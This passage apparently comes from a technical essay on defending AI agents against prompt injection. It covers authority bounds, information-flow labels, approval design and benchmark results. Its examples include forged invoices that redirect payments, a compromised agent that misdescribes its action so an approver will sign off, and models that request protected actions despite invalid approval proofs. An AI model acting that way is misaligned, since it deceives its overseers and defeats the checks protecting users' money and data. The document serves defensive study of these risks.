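This works only if the list of authors is passed along with the request. Fei and colleagues examined 78 Claude Code sub-agent transcripts, in which the parent agent's instructions arrived as a user message. A monitor that relied on message roles would have counted those instructions as the user's words. A CAPMAS token can hold any text as a restriction, so the monitor could add the authors' names to it, and no agent could remove them later.

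A sub-agent's answer needs a label too. In CAPMAS, the sub-agent works with a narrower copy of the main agent's token, and the main agent then continues with the original. If the sub-agent has read the supplier's email, its answer can bring the forged account number back to a main agent that is still allowed to make payments. The monitor should lower the main agent's bound before that agent reads the answer, as it would for any other tool result.

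Neither system fully covers authorship. CAPMAS uses a language model to judge whether the final action fits the user's request and the agents' instructions, which Veski and colleagues call a heuristic defence. AGENTCAP uses ordinary code to check where sensitive arguments came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, so it would stop the payment to 4471. But like PACT, it can miss an attack that triggers a harmful call with trusted arguments.

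On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4, and from 45.63% to 5.09% for the older GPT-4o. Without an attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that nobody had labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking sources through stored memories to future work, so the supplier's note could still influence the agent on Tuesday if it was saved to memory.

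### Checking the chain and what it has already done

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines delegation limits with a record of the session's earlier actions. The design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, or APC, gives each agent a set of permitted resources, actions and kinds of data, and intersects these sets at every handover. It also keeps a list of prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. That list can only grow as work passes from agent to agent. Before each action, software outside the model makes six checks:

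1. **Identity:** the agent has a verified place in the chain.
2. **Scope:** the action is within the agent's narrowed permissions and budget and doesn't complete a prohibited combination.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task, with these parameters and this version of the policy.
4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval.
5. **Evidence:** the system can record the action in its log.
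6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances, though the two AgentDojo groups overlap. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench are collections of simulated attacks on agents.

| Test | Instances | Result with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2 to 8 handovers | 99 | The expected decision every time |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | No data theft; 60.4% of other harmful actions still succeeded |
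| Agent Security Bench | 400 | No disruptive attacks succeeded; 30% of stealthy ones did |
| AgentDojo with a compromised model | 609 | No data or money left; 4.0% of destructive and 12.1% of manipulative attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, completion of the user's task | 949 | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points lower |
| Muruaga's own attacks and legitimate variants | 43 | 23 of 24 attacks blocked |

For the compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. Without APC, 38.6% of the destructive attacks and 90.5% of the manipulative ones succeeded. The loss of useful work was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and 13.9 points when the software refused those actions instead. Neither figure includes the time a real person would spend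 on approvals.

The protection against theft relies on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts succeeded. The declared task can also lift a prohibition. If Alice's task explicitly allows the agent to read invoices and make payments, APC permits that combination without checking who supplied the account number. Unless the payment is large enough to need approval, a forged account number could get through, whereas author labels would catch it.

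APC also starts a new history with every session. An agent can read confidential mail on Monday, save a note about it, and send the note to an outsider on Tuesday. Neither session contains a prohibited combination. This was the only attack in Muruaga's own set that succeeded. SPA stores a confidentiality label with each result, and a similar label on the note would still block Tuesday's message.

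## Restoring privileges by approval

Under the authority bound, an agent's privileges can only fall. This keeps the rule simple, but Alice's agent can never pay the supplier's invoice, however accurately software measures influence. If the company wants its agent to pay bills, someone allowed to spend its money has to accept the supplier's influence on a particular payment. Security researchers call this endorsement, an authorised decision to treat data as more trustworthy than its author.

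Attackers will look for ways to exploit such exceptions, so a company has to decide who may endorse, exactly what they endorse, and how long the endorsement lasts. Researchers studied these questions long before AI agents existed.

### Exceptions for trusted code

Stack inspection would prevent a trusted Java library from writing to its own log whenever an untrusted program called the library. Java therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as privilege-asserting. The inspection stops at that block and ignores the callers behind it.

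Pistoia and colleagues describe a library that keeps the name of its log file in a variable that any caller can change. An untrusted program sets the variable to the name of a password file and asks the library to start logging. The library asserts its privilege to write files, so the inspection never reaches the untrusted program, and the log overwrites the passwords. The programmer meant to allow writing to the log, but allowed writing to any file the caller named. Checking the file name's label as well as the callers prevents this. An approval to "pay the supplier's invoice" has the same flaw if the account number comes from the invoice.

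Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, based their rules on how businesses prevent fraud. In their model, people can change important records only through certified procedures. Such a procedure may accept outside input, but it must either turn every possible input into a valid record or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

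The short program that pays an invoice only if its total matches the order could be a certified procedure. The finance department would examine it once, and then nobody would need to approve each matching invoice. Such an examination is realistic for a few lines of ordinary code, but nobody can check what a language model would do with every possible email.

### What an outsider must not control

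In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification, a condition for releasing secrets safely. An attacker must not be able to affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give this example:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Suppose the value of x determines whether a program copies the secret variable z into the public variable y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases z, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret it releases. Similarly, if Alice lets her agent send the supplier "the relevant order", the supplier's email helps determine which order that is, so the supplier may be able to obtain someone else's order. Alice can prevent this by naming order 118 in her approval.

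Myers and colleagues found the condition too strict for many useful programs. A password check, for instance, has to depend on what a stranger types. They therefore let a program endorse some untrusted data, which gives that data limited influence over a release.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses a sealed-bid auction to show that endorsement needs its own condition. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer, and the program labels both bids so that neither person can read them alone. But the labels allow Bob's bid to contain secret data, so he can set it to Alice's bid plus one without seeing hers. The auctioneer then endorses a bid that Bob couldn't have written himself.

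Their solution, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse data only if everyone who influenced it could also read it. In the notation used for FIDES, the condition for endorsing x is

writers(x) ⊆ readers(x)

The decision to endorse must also come from a trusted part of the program. Cecchetti and colleagues combine this rule with robust declassification and call the result nonmalleable information flow.

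An agent could easily break the rule. Suppose Alice asks it to collect quotes from two suppliers, and the second one writes, "Our price is $10 below your best offer." The agent looks up the first supplier's confidential quote and enters a price of $3,190. Alice may see nothing wrong with that number, but the second supplier got the agent to base it on a quote that supplier wasn't allowed to read. The monitor should not let her endorse it as an independent bid.

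Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a reason to concentrate on these exceptions. They prove that, for programs that pass their checker, an attacker who can interfere at any time has no advantage over one who can interfere only where the program releases or endorses data. The proof covers a small programming language, so in an agent it could apply only to the software around the model.

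### Documents, values, calls and plans

The table shows how much influence the supplier keeps after different kinds of approval.

| What Alice approves | What the supplier can still influence |
|---|---|
| The whole invoice email | Anything the agent does after reading it |
| One value, such as an account number | Whether the agent pays, and any detail she hasn't approved |
| One call with fixed arguments | Whether the agent asks, and the contents of any file the call uses |
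| A plan made before the agent reads the email | Values the plan takes from the email, and which branch it follows |

Approving a whole document, as a maintainer does with a GitHub approval label, also approves any instruction in it that the approver overlooked. Approving a single value from the document is much narrower, especially if the isolated reader that extracts it can return only a number. But the agent can still misuse a correct value, for example by sending money to the correct account number when the company owes nothing.

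Approving a call with fixed arguments leaves the least room for manipulation, but the call may not show everything that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to fill `report.csv` with individual invoice lines instead. When the agent asks permission to email that file, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file contains invoice lines that the user has forbidden the agent to send.

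Plan approval can cover a whole task with one question, and people seem to examine plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, probably in part because plans give people more to disagree with. A plan is safest if it limits which values can be used later. "Pay the account in the order record" does this, but "pay the account on the invoice" lets the supplier choose the account.

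An approval also needs to expire, because a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. If Alice clicks "allow similar", the software has to decide what counts as similar. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) let only the amount and free text vary, the amount up to a cap and the text up to a length limit. The permission covers one tool in one session and expires after a set time or number of uses.

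Even these permissions can make an attack more likely to succeed. In one simulated attack, the attacker tried to extend an existing permission to a new recipient. The permissions reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver usually noticed changes, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often clicked without reading, because one careless click also approved later calls.

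### Approving the invoice payment

Suppose order 118 is for $3,200 and the supplier's account on file is 7730. Alice's agent has read the invoice, so its authority bound contains only the permission to file a ticket. A payment could then work like this:

1. The model proposes paying $3,200 to account 7730 for order 118.
2. The monitor stores the call instead of running it, and calculates a short code, or digest, from all its arguments. Changing any argument would change the digest.
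3. The monitor shows Alice the payee, amount and order number, taken from the stored call, alongside the company's order record.
4. Alice approves on a device the agent can't control. The device signs the digest, an approval number and an expiry time.
5. The monitor checks that Alice may make this payment and that nobody has already paid the order. It then marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

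If r is the privilege the call needs, the monitor now allows the call if

r ∈ B, or someone who holds r has approved this exact call

The limit on the agent's authority stays the same when Alice approves the payment. Afterward, the agent can still only file tickets, so the supplier can't use its email to exploit her approval for anything else. Bob couldn't approve the payment, because he isn't allowed to make one himself.

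Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment rules similarly require the code that confirms a remote payment to be linked to the payee and the amount. The payer must see both, and a change to either must make the code invalid. The order number adds protection against paying the same bill twice.

Many agent toolkits don't link approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues could test the link in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, someone could change the action after the user had approved it. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let the same approval work twice.

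### When the agent writes the question

If the supplier's email has fooled the model, the model's request to Alice might read, "Pay the invoice for order 118." That describes both the genuine payment and a payment of $4,900 to the forged account, 4471. The call needs Alice's decision because outsiders influenced the model, so it makes little sense for her to base that decision on the same model's summary.

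Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they saw a card that the software had built from the actual call.

The models caught 30% of all the attacks from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

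A card helps only if the approver relies on it. In simulated AgentDojo attacks where the agent lied about its action, a careful approver let through 54% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. An approver who believed whatever the agent wrote let through 54% either way, because the card also included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%.

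These approvers were all models or simulations, but Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each group saw a different amount of information:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
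| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The log and the combined statement both link a file to the data it came from, which exact arguments alone can't do. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain, and the combined statement gave no advantage when the violation required a chain of several steps. The statement also depends on the monitor, which found 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

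Half the requests in the study were unsafe. At work, nearly all requests would be harmless, so people would probably pay less attention. I would therefore consider 24.2% optimistic for a busy office.

### Requiring several people to approve

Some decisions need more than one person's approval. If Alice can approve payments only up to $5,000, the company might let her and a finance manager approve an $8,000 invoice together. Abadi and colleagues write this joint authority as Alice ∧ manager.

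Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure the protection by the smallest number of signers who could authorise a false claim:

κ = the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough

κ is 1 if any one manager can approve, and 2 if any two of three must approve. Each signature covers the claim, the action, the object and its version, the permitted scope and a time window. Repeated signatures from one person count once.

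The signers also have to be independent. Two agents that use Alice's credentials count as one signer. Two managers with separate credentials are harder to compromise, but one misleading summary could still fool both. Each should therefore see the actual call and have some way to check the facts. Clark and Wilson recommended a similar division of work, with different people ordering goods, recording their arrival and authorising payment.

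Zhu and colleagues found that models often ignored the approval requirements. When the proof of approval was invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool rejected every request, as designed, because ordinary code checked the proofs. The models' invalid requests show why the check shouldn't be left to the model.

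The check can't establish that a claim is true. In a separate test with Llama, enough compromised signers could produce a valid proof for a false claim, and the tool then carried out the action every time. Joint approval can also block useful work. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified. All the tasks were artificial, so that figure may be a poor guide to real offices. Even so, a builder should test legitimate requests as well as attacks.

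### How often people really check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for routine commands.

In a controlled test, a research company working for Anthropic gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

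The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its alternative, an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands and is now Claude Code's default on most plans. A classifier can veto a dangerous call, but it holds no payment privilege, so under the authority bound it can't approve an invoice in Alice's place.

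Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what a command would do. The reports cover only cases where an agent damaged files, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

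Repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, so software shouldn't treat it as a wish for broader permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" reduces fatigue by quietly expanding what the agent may do. A correctly configured sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted environment, avoids this expansion. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

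A second approver doesn't help much if neither person reads the request. If two people each approved dangerous calls 86.4% of the time, as the testers did, and decided independently, both would approve a dangerous call about 75% of the time. An attacker could also send many requests and wait for a mistake. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, these floods succeeded less often when pending requests were limited, but 45–60% still worked.

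The best remedy for Alice is probably to ask her less often. If the finance department certifies the invoice program, the program can pay invoices without asking her when they match their orders. She would then see only the mismatches, each with a specific discrepancy to investigate.

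## Testing the protection and counting the lost tasks

A company that puts a monitor in front of its agent's tools needs to measure both whether outsiders can still misuse the agent and how many ordinary requests now fail, because either problem is easy to eliminate alone. An agent with no monitor never refuses legitimate work, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure.

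### Changing only the outsider's text

Noninterference suggests a test for security: change one party's input and check that the protected output stays the same. For the authority bound, the protected output is every action that the author of the changed text couldn't have taken. The test for one author works like this:

1. Give the agent a request along with a harmless text by that author, and record every tool call that the software carries out.
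2. Repeat the request with the same data and labels, but with a different text by that author.
3. In both records, cross out the calls that need only privileges the author holds.
4. If the second record still contains a call, an argument or an order of calls that the first lacks, the author has influenced a protected action.

For the supplier, step 3 crosses out the tickets. The monitor has failed if the genuine invoice goes unpaid and the forged one results in a $4,900 payment.

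A call that is missing from the second record counts as lost work, not as a breach. Pistoia and colleagues make a similar allowance by limiting their proof to runs that finish. Approved calls need a separate check. For example, if Alice approves a payment to the account on an invoice, the payment should change when the invoice does.

Language models are also partly random, so two runs can differ even with identical text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, deal with this by pairing each attack text with a harmless one and comparing the rates:

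advantage = (share of attacked runs with a violation) − (share of harmless runs with a violation)

The experiments tested six kinds of defence on two small models, counting a failure when the output contained an unmistakable sign of one, such as the name of a forbidden tool. They measured what the model proposed, so the results would be the same if a monitor blocked the call afterwards. A builder who wants to test a monitor should count the calls that get past it.

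If a well-trained model ignores the injection, both records look the same whether or not the monitor works. It is better to assume that the attack on the model has succeeded and insert the attacker's call directly, as Muruaga did for the Agentic Principal Chain.

One pair of runs that differ refutes noninterference, but no number of matching pairs can prove it, because the property covers every text the author could write. Suppose a tester picks 300 attack texts at random from a large collection and finds no violation. If 1% of the collection caused violations, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate in the collection is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't cover texts outside the collection, which an attacker can also use. Attackers who adapt have beaten many published filters, so fixed lists of attacks overstate protection, as Ma, Li and colleagues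 (2026) found in *AutoDojo*.

A monitor made of ordinary code is small enough to prove correct, so the most valuable tests check the proof's assumptions, especially that the labels are correct and that every route to the outside world passes through the monitor.

### When the right action depends on the outsider

Plain noninterference is too strict a test for an agent that is supposed to use outside information. An agent that pays whatever amount is on the invoice fails it, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

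In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same untrusted text as data, but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if anything an outsider can make it do is something the reference agent would also do, given the same trusted inputs and some version of the untrusted text.

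Dongol's example is a request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Suppose the agent obeys everything it reads, and consider four invoices:

- An ordinary invoice passes, because the reference would make the same payment.
- An invoice with the instruction to change the payee to Mallory also passes, because the reference would pay Mallory if the payee field named Mallory.
- An invoice with the instruction to pay Mallory a further £1,000 fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.
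- An invoice with the instruction to delete Bob's email fails, because the reference never deletes anything during this task.

The order of events also matters. If an attacker delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, the agent fails the test even though it received the same trusted inputs and made the same payment as in a normal run. A reference that follows the cancellation would not pay at that point.

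Relative integrity lets a thief redirect the payment for the second invoice, which may be all the thief wants, because the plan takes the payee from the invoice. If the plan instead takes the payee from the company's order record, the reference can't pay Mallory for any invoice, and an agent that pays Mallory fails. The authority bound would block all of the first three payments if the invoice's author isn't allowed to spend the company's money. That makes it safer than relative integrity but much less useful.

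This comparison also needs a plan made before the agent reads any outside text, so it suits isolated designs such as CaMeL but not a basic agent whose model chooses each call as it goes.

### Harm within the limit

Even if a monitor enforces the authority bound perfectly, outsiders can cause trouble, for example by using the privileges they already have. The supplier is allowed to file tickets, so an instruction in its email could make Alice's agent file five hundred of them. The supplier could have filed them itself, but then the company would have seen the supplier's name on every ticket.

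The definition of a privilege matters even more for internal mail. Alice and Bob are both allowed to send it, so the bound lets Alice's agent send internal mail after reading a message from Bob. But the agent's mail carries Alice's name. If Bob's message makes the agent ask the finance team for an urgent payment, the team may comply because the request seems to come from Alice. The company could define the privilege as "send mail as Alice", which Bob lacks, but then the agent couldn't answer Bob's question about a meeting. A better compromise would probably be to mark the message as written by an agent that had read Bob's email.

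An outsider can also bias the agent's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews a submitted paper containing a sentence that says leading experts consider it the best work in the field. The agent gives the submitted paper too high a score. It makes no forbidden tool call, and if it only reports the score to an editor, it needs no privilege that the submitted paper's author lacks.

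Qu and colleagues use the term judgement integrity for resistance to this kind of influence. Let q be the user's question, d the document, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Adding irrelevant material δ to the document should leave the decision unchanged:

J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d)

They conclude that CaMeL and Progent don't enforce this, because both control tool calls, not the reasoning behind an answer. A builder can at least test for it by adding praise to a set of papers and comparing their scores before and after. Deciding what is irrelevant is the difficult part. Expert opinion shouldn't affect an agent's judgment of whether a proof is correct, but it might reasonably affect which restaurant the agent recommends.

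A third kind of harm is stopping the agent from working. Under the authority bound, a stranger who gets one email into the agent's context can remove most of the agent's privileges, even if the email contains only the word "thanks". Dongol's definition doesn't cover this harm because it leaves out availability.

Filters have a similar weakness. *AgentDyn* tested a filter that discarded a tool's entire output whenever PromptGuard2, a model that looks for injections, found one. With this filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.0% of tasks when there was no attack and 41.4% when there was. Without the filter, it completed 71.7% and 70.7%, so most of the drop under attack came from the filter.

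Approvals can fail in the same way. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Alice approves a reply, and the approval allows one use of the mail tool with any content. An injected message uses up the approval first, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted. Tying the approval to the exact reply she approved prevents this.

To test for disruption, a builder can add one harmless message from a stranger to each task and count how many tasks stop working.

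The authority bound also assumes that tools do only what they're supposed to. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 third-party add-ons for agents, in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability. An add-on can secretly copy Alice's passwords without the model's involvement, so checking the model's calls won't stop it.

### How quickly restrictions spread

Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels until they block ordinary work. It happens because a conservative merge can add restrictions but never remove them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a better arrangement of agents could slow it.

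They simulated teams of agents without using a language model. In the main experiments, each task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed results from earlier ones. The simulator assigned the calls to five agents at random and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on information from one, kept the sensitive label from then on. These labels concern secrecy, but a label for a stranger's text would spread the same way if every agent merged labels conservatively.

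Gregory and colleagues measured the share of calls that carried the label:

loss = restricted calls / all calls

They then subtracted the loss in an ideal layout, where agents had a direct link if one needed the other's result and no other links. The remainder is the excess loss, which comes from the arrangement and not from the task. With four sensitive calls, the results were roughly as follows:

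| Layout | How information travels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one coordinator | 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | 4 points |
| Ring | From neighbour to neighbour | 3 points |

In a task of 20 calls, five points is one extra restricted call. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, did as well as the ideal layout because no intermediary agent picked up labels while passing information on. This suggests that the star could be improved by having the coordinator handle results as sealed variables that its model can't read, as FIDES does, so that forwarding them needn't restrict it.

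In another experiment, with ten sensitive calls, Gregory and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 20. The total loss fell because restricting one agent did not restrict the others. But the excess loss mostly rose in the star, the hierarchy and the ring. The mesh avoided this increase but had many more links to monitor, since five agents have 10 possible links and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the total loss in every layout.

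These results help compare layouts, but they count restricted calls, not failed tasks. One restricted payment can make a task fail, while ten restricted calls that file tickets may not. The count also includes the sensitive calls, so if four out of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20% however well the company arranges its agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels as well as a good layout.

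Programmers had the same problem before agents existed. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems and tracked what share of assignments to variables and fields stored labelled data. This share rose steadily in most programs, and its peak averaged 20%.

Much of the spread came from following the branches the program took, in addition to the values it copied or used in a calculation. When the software followed only the values, the share was 45.4% lower. This simpler method still found every problem in the server programs, but it missed some browser scripts that secretly identified visitors, because those scripts passed the information through their choice of branch.

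It would be risky to assume that an agent's monitor can ignore choices too, because a prompt injection often works by changing which tool the agent chooses, whereas most of the JavaScript programs contained honest mistakes. The 20% figure doesn't apply to agents either. In a basic agent with one context, every call after the agent reads its first email from a stranger carries that stranger's label.

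### Tasks that depend on other people's instructions

In many benchmarks, a strict defence seems to lose few tasks because the agent can ignore every instruction it finds and still finish. By contrast, each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. For example, the agent may have to enter a code that a shop has emailed, fill in a form before a website offers a download, or fetch someone else's change before it can submit its own to GitHub. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

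The table gives the results for two of the 12 models. Each pair of figures shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the share of attacks that succeeded. PIGuard removes text that looks like an injection. DRIFT plans the tool calls at the start and uses a model to judge later changes to the plan.

| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks / attacks | GPT-4o: tasks / attacks |
|---|---|---|
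| None | 71.7% / 0.9% | 53.3% / 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 13.3% / 0.7% | 10.0% / 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 28.3% / 0.2% | 30.0% / 0.8% |
| Progent | 16.7% / 0.2% | 6.7% / 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, because it commits to a program before it sees the instruction. Progent updates its permissions as the agent works, but it often withheld a tool that the agent needed several steps later. Training the model to ignore instructions in data interfered less with the tasks. Meta SecAlign 70B, which was trained this way, completed 55.0% of them, though 9.0% of attacks still succeeded.

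Progent reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's useful work by 55 percentage points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time. That loss outweighs the protection against these attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that the attacks were weak for recent models. Adapting the attack to the benchmark's scenarios raised its success rate without a defence from 0.9% to 3.0%.

The number of lost tasks would also be different if a person were available to give approval. The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. The figures therefore describe unattended agents, and any design that relies on a user's approval was tested without it.

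Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks in both benchmarks into three groups by how much the user's request leaves open. In the first, the request is fully specified, giving the action and all its details. In the second, it names the action but leaves a detail, such as an amount or a recipient, to outside text. In the third, it leaves the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

| Benchmark | Fully specified | Details open | Action open |
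|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, without its office workspace | 17 | 36 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 18 | 30 | 12 |

Even a fully specified request in AgentDyn can run into an unexpected instruction, such as a demand for a code. Open requests were also more dangerous. On AgentDojo's standard attack, an undefended GPT-4o-mini obeyed 87.5% of injections when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but it makes sense that an agent looking for instructions would be more likely to accept a false one.

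Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo in these tests. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. A company that had looked only at the AgentDojo results would have greatly underestimated how many tasks it would lose by using Progent.

One defence, ROPE, protected well on both benchmarks without losing much work. It blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from outside text, so it could miss harmful calls with trusted arguments, as PACT does. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

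None of these tests used the authority bound, which could do better on some of the tasks. The bank that sends a one-time code can already move money in the user's account, and GitHub can already change the projects it hosts. If the software can verify the sender and has a record of those privileges, the bound lets the agent read the message and carry on. A filter that treats all outside text alike can't do this. (Whether an agent should read the code is another matter, since banks often send one to make sure a person is paying attention.)

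The bound also works when a user hands a job to someone with the right privileges. In one AgentDyn scenario, the user says that John has emailed about updating their GitHub project and asks the agent to follow his instructions. The agent may change the project if John may, but not if he is a stranger, whatever the user has asked for.

Qu and colleagues would permit more, because they treat a request such as "follow this recipe" as permission to act on the recipe's instructions, within the scope of what the user has delegated. This matches what people mean, but software would have to work out the scope. For example, the agent should be able to use the ingredients listed in the recipe, but the recipe probably shouldn't determine where the agent buys them.

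### A bug report from outside

A developer of GitHub's MCP server made a practical objection in the August 2025 discussion that produced the authority bound. Suppose an agent is working on a company's private code, which uses an outside library that has a bug. The agent needs to search the library's public issues for a report of the bug. Searching exposes the agent to strangers' text while it has access to private data, but it can't easily finish its task otherwise.

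The authority bound lets the agent run the search but not finish the task. Once the agent has read the report, it has only the privileges of the report's author, who can't read or change the company's code. Programmers look up other people's bug reports all the time, so the bound would interrupt a large part of an ordinary coding job.

The developer answered that the acceptable risk depends on how independently the agent works and how closely someone watches it. The developer described GitHub's coding agent as highly autonomous, though with good oversight, so at the time it used the server in read-only mode with access to one project. In the VS Code editor, the default settings gave an agent wider access, but the user had to approve every change. The developer was comfortable with this as long as a person inspected each call.

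This distinction is sensible, but it relies on people inspecting changes carefully, and most testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Requiring approval for changes also doesn't prevent reads that leak information, such as when the agent opens a web address that contains part of the private code.

Isolation helps with some bugs. If the library's maintainers have fixed the problem in a later release, a separate reader can return just the version number, and ordinary code can check that the release exists. But if the report describes a workaround, the main agent needs to understand text that a stranger wrote.

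Another participant in the discussion, a programmer, preferred to limit the damage in advance. They ran coding agents without approvals in a fresh container, with source code that could leak without much harm and an access token with a $25 spending limit. This works well for open-source projects, but the programmer admitted that it gets much harder when theft of the code would matter.

### One hundred requests

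Benchmarks give completion rates, but they don't show a company which of its own tasks it would lose. Suppose Alice makes 100 requests in a week. The numbers here are invented, and they assume that the model makes no mistakes, so that every failure comes from the rules. The requests differ in what outside text has to decide:

- In 40 requests, it decides nothing. Alice might ask the agent to tell Bob the time of a meeting. In 10 of these, the agent has already come across a stranger's text, perhaps in a search result.
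- In 25, it supplies only the wording of a report. Alice wants to read 15 of the reports herself, and the other 10 go to colleagues.
- In 15, it decides whether the agent goes ahead, as when an invoice has to match an order.
- In 12, it supplies an important value, such as the account number for a new supplier.
- In 8, it chooses the action. Three of these come from colleagues who may take the action themselves, such as Bob arranging a meeting.

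The table shows how many requests the agent can finish without asking Alice anything. Under conservative tracking, one model works in one context, and the bound on its authority can only fall. Under isolation, the main model never reads outside text, and a sub-agent handles colleagues' requests with the privileges they share with Alice.

| What outside text decides | Requests | Conservative tracking | Isolation | Left for Alice to approve |
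|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| The wording of a report | 25 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Whether to go ahead | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| An important value | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| The action | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 68 | 32 |

Conservative tracking loses 10 requests in the first row because of unrelated text. Estimating influence, as Sightline does, could recover some of them. The totals are in the same range as the averages in the FIDES tests, which were about 44% with everything tracked and 61% with text hidden. Isolation would do somewhat worse in practice than in the table, because separating the planner from the reader caused some tasks to fail in tests of CaMeL even without policies.

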